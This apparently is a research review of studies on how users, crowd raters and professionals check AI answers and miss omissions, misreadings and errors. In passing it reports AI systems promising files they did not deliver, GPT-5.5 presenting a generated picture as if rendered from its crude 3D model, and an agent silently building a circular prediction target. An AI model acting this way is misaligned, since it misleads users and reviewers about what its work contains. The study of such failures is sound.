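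Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people visited a website, consulted another AI tool or sent the chatbot a message. This suggests that the wrong answers didn't look wrong enough to prompt a check. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources and more likely to question the same chatbot further. But Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so some participants may have lost trust because their checks had turned up errors.

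Participants did not answer more accurately when they visited more ordinary websites. The visits may still have helped, since people may open more pages when they are already struggling. But some pages were misleading. For a question about which South American country ranks second to Brazil in plant biodiversity, a Wikipedia entry supported the chatbot's wrong answer, Venezuela, over the correct one, Colombia. Participants said they mostly looked for agreement between sources, which fails when several sources share an error.

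People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate, and the researchers suggest consulting such tools as an alternative way to verify answers. In their more detailed analysis, however, a given participant was no more accurate on questions where they used more AI tools than usual, so the difference may come from the kind of people who use several tools. When the chatbot was wrong, using other AI tools had no significant effect on accuracy.

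The chatbot's warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer, but didn't change how much they checked. Yazan and colleagues take the increased agreement as a sign that warmth increases overreliance. But the estimated effect on agreement with correct answers was nearly as large, and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057, against 0.030 for wrong answers). If warmth has an effect, it seems more likely that it makes people slightly more agreeable in general, which does harm only when the chatbot is wrong.

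### Citations that few people inspect

Citations can reassure people who never look at them, even though they should make checking easier. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some participants saw citations that matched the answer, while others saw citations drawn at random from earlier participants' questions.

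Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. They trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with matching ones, but Ding and colleagues report that even random citations increased trust compared with none.

The matching citations did not show what ChatGPT's answer was based on, because the researchers found them by searching Google for related pages after ChatGPT had written the answer. Participants therefore could not use them to judge how well the answer fit its sources.

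Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked when a participant moved the mouse over it, which displayed the web address but not the page. By this measure, participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and 83 of the 197 participants who received citations checked at least one. Some of the mouse movements may have been accidental, and the counts don't show how many people opened a page or compared it with the answer.

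People who checked an answer's citations tended to trust it less. The researchers expected this, on the theory that people monitor those they distrust. With random citations, checking could also reduce trust, since people might see an irrelevant web address. Participants who checked random citations gave the answers an average trust rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, but the difference was not significant. Random citations may therefore stop raising trust once people look at them, although those who looked may have been more sceptical to begin with.

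The experiment may also have created omissions by accident, because the researchers cut answers longer than three sentences down to three. Participants had asked the questions themselves, so this could have been a good test of whether people notice missing content in answers they care about. But they rated only trust, and the paper doesn't report how their ratings differed between shortened and complete answers.

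### When the user's request leaves something out

In all these experiments, the fault was in the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, show that much can also go wrong before the chatbot replies. They gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked which conditions might be relevant and what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or trusted health websites.

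The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often a model named at least one relevant condition in each case.

| Model | Given the full scenario | At any point in a conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, and the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The models alone were right about what care to seek 56.3% of the time on average. Participants using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

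Information got lost in both directions between participants and the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In 9 of those 16, the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. One participant with a gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The scenarios deliberately included irrelevant details, so participants had to decide what to pass on, as patients do.

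Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario were signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistency, but only the second participant had said that the headache came on suddenly. The missing detail may partly explain the bad advice given to the first.

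This kind of gap is particularly hard to notice from the answer, because the answer can fit everything the user wrote. Rereading the request wouldn't help, since the detail is missing from both. A competent doctor given the same message would have asked when the headache started, so the model is partly responsible for the gap even though it did not misread anything.

The models also misread some requests. In two of the 30 conversations, the model focused on a term that wasn't central to the scenario ("pre-eclampsia" and "Saudi Arabia"). Another conversation included both part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number. Incomplete requests were more common than clear misreadings in this sample, but 30 conversations are too few to show how much each contributed to the overall results. Some users caught a misreading. In one case, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney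 stone, and the participant steered the conversation back to the right conclusion.

Even when the model named a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their final answer. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better at identifying the correct ones than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

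All three models are now old, and participants were acting out scenarios, so they had less reason to be careful than someone in real pain. Newer models may ask better questions, but simulations probably can't show whether they do. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with AI-simulated patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would struggle with. The benchmarks described earlier that use simulated users to test changing requests may also underestimate how much is lost when a real person has to explain what they need.

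## What annotators and professionals reward when they rate answers

In a rating study, people score answers or choose the better of two, and researchers work out which qualities influenced their judgments. The faults in the answers are usually ones that AI systems really make, because researchers don't have to plant them. But a judgment is only indirect evidence of what the rater noticed. Someone who gives an incomplete answer full marks may have missed the gap, or may have seen it and not minded.

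Ratings also affect how chatbots behave, because developers use them in training. Typically, a developer trains a second model on many people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones people prefer, then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. If raters overlook omissions, this training does little to prevent them.

Crowd workers tend to give higher scores to answers that sound confident, and longer answers also tend to get higher ratings. Professionals who compare finished pieces of work most often mark AI systems down for not following the instructions. But the two groups have judged very different material, so expertise may not explain the difference.

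### What an overall score reflects

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested which faults an overall score reflects. One group of crowd workers rated answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked whether each answer contained any of ten types of error. The 900 answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models.

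The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. False statements and misrepresentations of material in the request lowered it much less. Four of the ten types had no measurable effect, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts, so the study can't show whether raters care about them.

None of the ten types is an omission. A refusal leaves out everything, but raters can't miss it. The list includes broken format or length requirements and irrelevant content, but the table in the invented leave-policy example could have met those requirements and contained nothing irrelevant while covering only full-time staff. The study therefore doesn't show how much a missing sub-question lowers a score.

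As an attention check, the researchers sometimes paired an answer with one written for a different prompt. Raters gave the misplaced answer the lower score more than 97% of the time. They were far better at spotting the mismatch than Rogers and Norton's listeners were at spotting a politician's dodge, but the raters had the prompt and a proper answer in front of them.

The workers who marked errors also judged the misplaced answers less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither quality depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly form an overall impression, which then influences how they judge each type of error. If so, a good first impression might also make an answer seem more complete than it is, but the study did not test this.

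### Confident answers

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write more or less assertively. They also checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves, to estimate the true error rates. Crowd workers underestimated how often answers were false or misrepresented the request, especially when the answers were assertive.

Tone had no significant effect on how often workers reported irrelevant content or broken format requirements, probably because raters can check both against the prompt without knowing the subject. A confident tone may therefore hide factual errors better than it hides failures to follow instructions.

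Crowd workers thought cautious answers contained false statements more often than answers written in the models' normal tone, but by the researchers' own count they contained them less often. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter. Overall scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), though Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may simply come across as more assertive.

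### Attractive answers that miss the instruction

An answer can look better than another and still not do what the user asked. For *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) collected 419 pairs of answers in which one follows the instruction and the other doesn't. In 319 of the pairs, they chose or wrote the second answer to mislead the judge, for instance with a more engaging tone.

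To make some of these pairs, they found a similar but different instruction and paired an answer to it, usually from a stronger model, with a weaker model's answer to the original instruction. The first answer was fluent but responded to the wrong instruction.

In a study by Zeng and colleagues, two of the researchers agreed 94% of the time on which answer followed the instruction. The paper cites agreement of 63% and 66% in two ordinary human preference datasets, where guessing would give 50%. But the team had already rewritten or discarded pairs without a clear winner, and the two researchers knew which quality to judge. The 94% shows that careful people can agree about instruction following when asked about it, but not that users would choose the answer that follows the instruction without being told to look for it.

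The pairs were mainly a test of AI judges. When asked only to pick the better answer, GPT-4 chose correctly in 73% of the misleading pairs. Adding a few rules, such as giving priority to whether an answer honestly carries out the instruction, raised this to 81%. GPT-4 is an old model, but the improvement resembles the difference between what people detect unprompted and what they detect when prompted. This suggests that developers who want ratings to reflect instruction following should tell raters to look for it.

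### Length as a stand-in for completeness

Readers can see an answer's length at a glance, whereas its coverage is hard to judge. Length is a reasonable clue to coverage, since a longer answer has room for more of the necessary content. But an answer can also be long because it repeats itself or discusses things nobody asked about.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they value in AI answers with how they rate those answers. Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey of people's priorities did not include it. The table shows how ratings changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

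| Feature of the answer | Change in rating points |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Caution markers | +0.05 |
| Refusal or disclaimer language | −2.14 |

The analysis controlled for the prompt and for which model wrote each answer, so the result doesn't just reflect better models writing more. But the comparison with length may be unfair to relevance, because software can count words exactly but can only approximate relevance, and a noisy measure tends to make a quality look less important than it is.

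Together, these features explained fairly little of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Which model wrote the answer and where the answer appeared accounted for 19.5% of that variation, and adding the features raised this to 25.6%.

Raters may have taken length as a sign of completeness, but these figures could also mean that raters like detail or that the longer answers covered more. Researchers could separate these explanations by padding an answer with repetition and asking whether raters then consider it more complete.

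### When training would reward an omission

A simple calculation shows how missed omissions could affect training. Suppose raters choose between a complete answer and a more attractive one that leaves something out. Let d be the share of raters who notice the omission, all of whom choose the complete answer. Let s be the share of the remaining raters who choose the attractive one. The complete answer then gets this share of the votes:

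d + (1 − d)(1 − s)

It wins a majority only if d is greater than (s − 0.5)/s.

| Raters who prefer the attractive answer if they miss the omission (s) | Raters who must notice it for the complete answer to win (d) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 17% |
| 70% | 29% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 100% | 50% |

In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, doctors corrected faulty AI drafts about a third of the time. If raters noticed the omission at that rate, the complete answer would win when s is 70% but lose when s is 80%. So ratings can favour complete answers even if most raters miss the omission, provided the incomplete answer isn't much more attractive.

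The calculation probably overestimates how often raters who notice an omission choose the complete answer. In Łajewska and colleagues' study of false answers, most workers who mentioned missing information were still satisfied with the answer. If some raters who notice the omission choose the attractive answer anyway, even more raters have to notice it for the complete answer to win.

Training may also pick up raters' other biases. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. They call this evidence preliminary, and the models also differed in other ways. Developers can also train models on requirements that a program checks, as Pyatkin and colleagues did, so that the training doesn't depend on what raters notice.

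### Professionals comparing finished work

The best-known study of how professionals judge AI answers is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, wrote tasks based on their own work. The main results cover 220 tasks, which took a professional nearly seven hours on average. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished product made by a human expert.

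Other professionals from the same occupation compared the AI's work with the expert's, without being told which was which. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because some graders may have recognised a model's style, and Grok's name occasionally appeared in its work.

Graders rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the expert's, the highest share of any model. The researchers grouped the graders' written explanations to find out why models lost. Across models, the most common reason was failing to follow instructions fully.

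| Model | Most common reason for losing | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Not following instructions | Strongest on appearance, such as slide layout |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not following instructions | Often promised files it didn't deliver, ignored reference data or used the wrong format |
| Grok 4 | Not following instructions | Had the same problems as Gemini, but few accuracy errors |
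| GPT-5 | Poor formatting | Fewest instruction failures, and few accuracy errors |

These reasons for losing don't show how often each fault occurred. The researchers assigned each piece of work at most one reason, so a report that ignored a data file and also contained a wrong total would count only once. Instruction failures may also be easier to find than accuracy errors, since a grader can spot a missing file by reading the request but has to redo a calculation to find a mistake in it.

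The categories also mix omissions, such as promised files that the model never delivered, with failures to use the right material, such as ignoring reference data. Patwardhan and colleagues even give "carefully following instructions" as an example of GPT-5's strength in accuracy.

Some of the work that lost a comparison was still usable. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic. In 23% of the ratings, they disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's version. Nearly half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", a category that included work with less helpful detail than the expert's.

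GDPval's requests were clearer than many real ones, and graders considered 89% of them well specified. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the reference files. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) acknowledges that a lawyer, for example, may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach. GDPval therefore measures whether models meet stated requirements more than whether they understand vague requests.

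Models may also catch some of these faults if told to check their work. The researchers gave GPT-5 a longer prompt with several checks, one of which was to summarise the instructions and match them to the parts of the work that addressed them. Its win rate rose by five percentage points, but the matching step may have contributed little because most of the prompt concerned formatting.

### What a thorough review costs

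Reviewing a piece of AI work for the first time took the professionals 109 minutes on average, compared with 404 minutes to do the task from scratch. Patwardhan and colleagues used these figures to estimate how much time a professional would save by trying a model first and redoing the task if the result was worse than their own. If M is the model's working time, R the review time, H the time a professional needs and w the model's win rate, the expected time is:

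M + R + (1 − w)H

GPT-5 took about 4 minutes and had a win rate of 39%. A professional would spend 109 minutes reviewing its answer and, in the other 61% of cases, 404 minutes redoing the task. The average total is about 360 minutes (4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404), which is about 45 minutes less than doing the task without AI. With GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, the same approach would take an hour longer than working without AI. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a professional, but after review and rework the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast.

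The calculation assumes that the reviewer always recognises inferior work. It also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes, as the researchers note. A quicker review would increase the calculated time savings, but it would probably also miss more faults.

### Would a client accept it?

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, used a stricter test than GDPval's comparisons. They collected 240 freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and data analyses, which had taken professionals 28.9 hours on average. Trained evaluators compared the AI's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work for only 2.5% of the projects.

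The researchers identified the faults in the AI's work from about 400 evaluations. One piece of work could have several.

| Fault | Share of AI work affected |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Many of these faults were obvious, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Evaluators had about 20 minutes per project but took only 11.4 on average, partly because they could stop as soon as they found a critical flaw.

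The evaluators judged completeness against the freelancer's work, so they did not penalise the AI for leaving out something minor that the freelancer had also left out. This is fair as a comparison, but it can hide omissions the two share. Mazeika and colleagues preferred these overall judgements to detailed rubrics because work could meet the individual criteria and still fall below professional standards.

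AI agents have since improved quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. Across 240 projects, the number of acceptable pieces of work rose from 6 to 99 in about a year, an increase far too large to be due to chance.

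Some of the improvement may come from a better setup. In the July tests, agents had up to 24 hours per project, professional software, and an AI critic that compared their work with the brief and sent it back for revision. The scores also don't show which faults have become rarer. Claude Fable 5.2 still failed on 58.7% of the projects, so in principle its work could be incomplete as often as the 2025 agents' work was.

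The remaining faults may be harder to see. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator instead of rendering its 3D model, which was crude and malformed. An evaluator who looked only at the picture would have missed this.

An automated judge was less reliable on newer models. The Center for AI Safety adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on earlier models, then used it on two new ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models well, but it greatly overestimated how much of their work a client would accept.

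### How far graders agree

Agreement between graders shows how much a rating depends on who gives it. Raw agreement percentages are hard to compare because some would be high even if people graded at random.

| Judgement | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer, two ordinary collections | 63% and 66% | 50% |
| Which answer follows the instruction, Zeng and colleagues | 94% | 50% |
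| AI's or expert's work, GDPval | 71% | About 56% if all three verdicts are equally common |
| Acceptable to a client, Remote Labor Index | 94.4% | About 94% if each evaluator accepts 3% of the work |
| Better of two AI attempts, Remote Labor Index | 56.9% | 33% |

GDPval allowed ties and gave half credit when one grader chose a tie and another chose a winner, so chance agreement is above 50%. Agreement of 71% is therefore low enough that personal judgement could still affect many ratings, even among people in the same occupation.

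The 94.4% agreement between evaluators for the Remote Labor Index shows little, because they rejected nearly everything. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers provided better evidence by reviewing every piece of work that evaluators had accepted. Two researchers also regraded 50 random projects and found no wrongly rejected work.

Agreement among graders should become more informative as they have more acceptable work to judge, but it may also fall. Mazeika and colleagues expect graders to disagree more as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and longer reviews to counter this.

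### Do professionals notice more than crowd workers?

Professionals may notice more because they have the full brief, enough time and a clear idea of what the finished product should look like. This fits Sanbonmatsu and colleagues' finding that a second description drew attention to what the first one lacked. An expert's finished work could help graders in the same way.

But none of these studies gave the same work to professionals and crowd workers, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the graders. The tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index had more requirements than a typical crowd-rating prompt, which gave models more chances to miss one. Many of the faults in 2025 were also so obvious that an untrained person would have noticed them.

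Time is probably not the whole explanation either. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index spent about a tenth as long on each piece of work as GDPval's professionals did, yet the researchers found no wrongly rejected work in their sample. This was possible largely because one serious flaw was enough to reject a piece. Confirming that work has no serious flaws takes longer, which matters more now that AI systems produce acceptable work more often.

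Expertise alone doesn't seem to be enough to catch faulty answers. The doctors in the experiment by Biro and colleagues knew their subject but still missed most of the faulty drafts. They were editing replies to patients rather than grading them, and had no colleague's finished reply to compare with the draft. Most people who use a chatbot at work are in a similar position. The manager in the invented example had the request and the current policy, but no finished table with a row for part-time staff.

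## Watching people check answers in their own work

Unlike someone grading answers, a person using a chatbot for their own work has to decide whether to check an answer at all, and what to check it against. Researchers can observe some of these decisions by asking people to *think aloud*, or say what is on their minds as they work. In these sessions, people cared whether answers fitted their requests, but they often compared the two only after something had made them suspicious.

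### Sixteen researchers and their own tasks

Visani Scozzi and colleagues ran the study closest to ordinary use. Their participants, 11 doctoral students and 5 postdoctoral researchers, brought tasks they had already planned to do with a chatbot. Each worked for 30 minutes while thinking aloud, then discussed the session in a 15-minute interview. Most used ChatGPT, and others used Gemini, Copilot or Perplexity. Three people did two tasks each, for a total of 19: five sets of questions about a topic, four literature searches, four summaries of papers, three searches for research ideas and three searches for a method.

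The team told participants that the study was about how they look for information with chatbots, and didn't mention checking until afterwards. The sessions therefore come fairly close to showing what people notice unprompted, although an observer sometimes asked them what they were doing. The team also chose tasks that gave people something to check, so the sessions probably contain more checking than everyday use does.

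### What made them check

In the study, seven factors influenced whether people checked an answer: the type of task, how important checking seemed, its benefits and drawbacks, how accurate the answer seemed, trust in the chatbot, the illusion of relevance, and inconsistencies within the conversation. Several factors usually applied at once.

Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for a paper, a thesis or another piece of research. This saves effort if they discard most of what they find. But Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that users who put off checking may never do it. Users who check later may also miss more omissions. By then they are likely to be checking the claims they decided to keep, and Hernandez and colleagues' experiments on products suggest that people are worse at noticing missing information after a delay.

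Six participants noticed an inaccuracy and let it pass. One saw that a summary of a paper listed the model as GPT-4 instead of GPT-4V, but decided the difference didn't matter. She did check where the paper's data came from, because the point of her task was to understand the dataset. A user who doesn't react to a fault may therefore have seen it and judged it harmless.

Participants who knew the topic sometimes checked the answer and sometimes accepted it. Two went to the source because the chatbot seemed to have misattributed a claim. Another accepted the suggestion of "intersectionality" because she already knew the concept, and planned to consult digital libraries later. Unfamiliarity also led to both responses. A participant who was new to a type of evaluation recognised that she was an outsider and began looking for sources, but then accepted a method she hadn't heard of: "I have never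 heard of this. So this is, I guess, useful".

Participants tended to check a summary if they knew the paper and accept it if they didn't. This is understandable, since readers can compare a summary with a paper they already know. But those who had never read the paper most needed to check, because they couldn't tell what the summary had left out.

One successful check could also make people stop checking. A participant who had previously received inaccurate quotations looked up one of four quotations in the original paper. She found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph, took this as confirmation and left the other three unchecked.

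### The illusion of relevance

One of two cues that made answers seem to fit when they didn't was an opening paragraph that paraphrased the prompt. When people restate a question in conversation, they usually give the other person a chance to correct them before they continue. A chatbot restates the question and answers it in the same message, so the user can't correct it first, and the rest of the answer may not match the restatement.

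The other cue was a list of sources with relevant titles or descriptions. One participant suspected that a paper had come up only because she had used a certain word. The title looked relevant, but she had to check the paper to find out that it had no bearing on her question.

The clearest case is a participant, P7, who wanted papers on storytelling in participatory design (design done together with the people who will use the result) for health conditions. The answer to his second prompt didn't focus on storytelling, which seemed to confuse him. He scrolled back to his first prompt, saw that it contained the word "narratives", and briefly thought his own wording had caused the problem. Then he reread the first answer and found that its opening paragraph did mention storytelling, but he thought the papers below it lacked that focus too: "it didn't suggest, I think, storytelling papers as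 such".

The opening connected "narratives" with storytelling, which suggests that the chatbot had understood the request. The fault was probably in how it searched for papers or chose among them. A good restatement of the task is therefore some evidence that the system understood it, but hardly any evidence about whether the rest of the answer fits it. P7 could have found the gap right after the first answer by checking whether each paper was about storytelling. He found it only after he had based a second request on that answer.

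Other participants who met such mismatches also first suspected their own prompts. They compared a prompt with parts of the answer only after rereading the prompt and finding it accurate enough. This was laborious because the answer seemed to fit at first and the mismatch appeared further down. For example, one participant saw that an answer named the right impairment at the top but then gave results about blind people.

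As a precaution, one participant ignored the opening paragraph, and two started new chats because they worried that the chatbot would confuse their prompts. Tack and colleagues' tests suggest that starting a new chat is reasonable. Skipping the opening is riskier because, although it removes a misleading cue, the opening may be where users can most easily see that the system has misread the request.

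Visani Scozzi and colleagues write that the illusion affected many participants, but they don't give a count, and their examples of the two cues come from six people. Observation also can't show that the paraphrase caused P7's late discovery, since he might have overlooked the gap anyway. An experiment could test this by giving people the same answer with and without the opening paraphrase.

*How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam and Choi, 2026) is a similar study that supports the general pattern. In it, 15 researchers worked on assigned tasks close to their own fields, using a tool of their choice and two literature tools, Research Rabbit and Elicit. One participant described a citation as real but said "there really is no connection" to the topic. Another said that without a long, detailed prompt, an answer "sounds relevant but not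 specific". Some of these remarks were about earlier experiences with ChatGPT rather than faults that arose during the sessions.

### What each check could find

The table shows how the strategies that Visani Scozzi and colleagues describe relate to the layers set out earlier. The last weakness is a general risk, and all the others come from the sessions.

| Strategy | What it mainly tests | Weakness |
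|---|---|---|
| Find a source for a claim | Correctness | One participant asked three times and got invented references and the same two links |
| Confirm that a source exists | Whether the source is real | Some links led to missing or different pages |
| Judge the author or publisher | Source fit | The answer might not name the publisher |
| Look up a claim in its source | Faithfulness | Searching for the chatbot's words failed if it had rephrased the source |
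| Ask again more precisely | Depends on the question | One participant asked about a confusing term and still didn't understand it |
| Compare the answer with the prompt | Instruction following and coverage | An opening that echoed the prompt hid the mismatch |
| Ask another chatbot | Correctness | Two chatbots can share an error |

Most of these checks started from something in the answer, and none involved deciding in advance what a complete answer should contain. Two participants came closest to checking coverage independently when they noticed that a long answer cited only a few of the sources listed with it and went through the full list.

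Checking could even create a gap. P7 didn't want systematic reviews, so he rejected a paper that the search tool Consensus had wrongly labelled as one. He may have lost a useful paper.

One of Gautam and Choi's participants complained that he couldn't tell how a literature tool chose the papers it added. If an important paper is missing, such a user can't know whether the tool excluded it as irrelevant or never found it. Participants judged papers partly by recognising leading authors in their field. An expert could also use that knowledge to notice who is missing, but a newcomer couldn't. Eight of the 15 participants also rechecked details such as names, years and citations by hand.

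### Checking what was done and checking the result

Data analysts can check an AI's work by following its steps or by asking whether the data make sense. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professionals at a software company do both. The researchers asked the analysts to imagine that an intern had asked an AI assistant a question and was unsure of the answer. The analysts could see a detailed statement of the goal, the intern's shorter prompt, the AI's explanation and code, and the data at each stage.

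Analysts started with the AI's steps in 41 of 52 reviews. On 31 occasions, they had noticed a possible problem but not yet confirmed an error. They turned to the data or kept looking at it on 17 of these, and mostly kept following the steps on the rest.

Either method can miss a misread request if the analyst adopts the AI's reading. In one task, the intern's prompt asked how many items bought in November had been returned. The goal was to count distinct products, but the AI counted units. One analyst looked through the original data and used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should be. The AI's result matched, so the analyst declared it correct. The analyst checked carefully but took the standard from the answer being checked, much as the students in Sanbonmatsu and colleagues' study took their idea of a good bicycle description from the one they had just read.

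Analysts could do better when they had something independent to check the AI's answer against. In a task about air fares, one analyst worked out the steps independently and then saw that the AI had left out an average. Another task asked for the five top-rated Nivea products, and the AI overlooked those sold under the brand name "Nivea Men". One analyst noticed that brand in the data tables, which still included the missing products.

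Gu and colleagues also observed that analysts often noticed errors faster when the AI stated its assumptions. In a task about hotel rankings, the AI wrote that it was assuming a column named "2021" held each hotel's rank that year, and two analysts saw that this was wrong. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the stated assumptions may not be why analysts noticed the errors faster.

Analysts missed some errors even though a practice task with a planted error had prompted them to look for mistakes. They noticed no problem in 18 of the 52 reviews, but only 13 reviews were of an error-free analysis, so they noticed nothing wrong in at least five reviews of faulty ones.

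### A complete answer that is worthless

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals half an hour to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. They worked with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The data contained no record of who had left, and the written brief said so. Afterwards, eight of the 20 could not say whether the data included that information.

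The agent tended to fill the gap by calculating a stand-in for "left the company" from some of the columns, then using the same columns to predict it. A model built this way can be more than 90% accurate and still reveal nothing about who leaves, because it only recovers the agent's own formula. Of the fifteen participants who ended up with a trained model, eleven submitted one with this flaw, and none of the eleven noticed it.

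One of the 20, a designer with little experience of data science, sent the agent only two prompts. He gave the whole brief in the first, then gave the list of required outputs in the second and asked, "Does this MVP prototype include all of these requirements?" (An MVP, or minimum viable product, is a basic first version.) His work got full marks for completeness, but it had the same flaw, and he could not explain how his model worked.

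The second prompt was a sensible check of instruction following, and the outputs were all there. But it could only test what was on the list, which didn't include the requirement that the prediction not be circular. He also left the check to the agent that did the work. A person going through the same list might have stopped to think about one of the items, though they would have needed some knowledge of the subject to see the problem.

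Another designer tried to read the agent's work line by line, but she also ended up with a complete, largely invalid analysis that she could not explain. In a separate exercise without AI, participants reviewed a flawed plan and a flawed analysis. More than half raised most of the faults that were stated in the text, but almost nobody raised those that required comparing a statement with the evidence. For example, all 20 participants missed that the analysis reported correlations close to zero and then discussed what a negative correlation would mean.

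People who understood their work better finished less of it, 30% on average compared with 76% for the others. Some of this trade-off comes from the time limit, since the company that used the task in hiring had given applicants several days. But people at work have deadlines too, and it is much easier to notice that work is unfinished than that the person who did it didn't understand it.

### What users of answer engines found missing

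*Answer engines* are search tools that write a summary with citations instead of only listing links. In *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) observed 21 people who had a doctorate or were studying for one. Each used Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat alongside Google, first for technical questions from their own field and then for questions on debated topics. The researchers grouped participants' complaints into 16 limitations, six of which concern whether an answer fits the task, covers it or uses suitable sources.

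| Complaint | Participants who raised it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Too little detail | 21 | Coverage |
| One-sided answers to debate questions | 19 | Coverage |
| Selective use of what a source contains | 19 | Coverage and faithfulness |
| Too few sources | 19 | Coverage |
| Lost or assumed context, without asking the user | 17 | Task reading |
| Untrustworthy or outdated sources | 12 | Source fit |

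The other ten mostly concern citations, tone and the design of the interface.

These people noticed gaps far more readily than would be expected from omission neglect, but their situation made gaps easier to notice. They knew their subjects, had been asked to comment, and could compare the answer with Google's results for the same question. The counts are also of people who complained at least once, so they don't measure how many faulty answers those people caught.

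Whether a one-sided answer is incomplete can depend on the request. A typical debate question was "Why should zoos exist?" An answer that lists only reasons in favour fits the wording of the question, but participants also wanted the reasons against. Some noticed the omission when they opened a cited source that covered both pros and cons. This check is useful because readers don't need to know the arguments beforehand.

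Participants clicked on fewer sources when a question leaned towards their own view (0.48 on average) than when it leaned the other way (1.72). Venkit and colleagues found that the engines' answers tended to follow the question's slant, so people checked less when the answer was more likely to omit arguments against their own opinion.

Participants clicked on about one source per question with the answer engines and nearly four with Google. This doesn't necessarily mean they were less careful, because the engines displayed only about four sources and had already written an answer. In the researchers' automated test of the three engines, roughly 50% to 80% of answers to debate questions gave only one side. Perplexity did worst even though it wrote the longest answers, which is another reason not to take length as a sign of completeness.

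### How far the sessions resemble ordinary use

Only one of these studies observed people doing tasks that were entirely their own without telling them that checking was of interest.

| Study | Whose requests | Were people asked to judge the answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Visani Scozzi and colleagues | Their own | No |
| Venkit and colleagues | Their own technical questions, then set debate questions | Asked for reactions to each engine |
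| Gautam and Choi | Set tasks close to their fields | Yes, in one task |
| Ma and colleagues | A set task | Only in the exercise without AI |
| Gu and colleagues | Prepared by the researchers | Yes |

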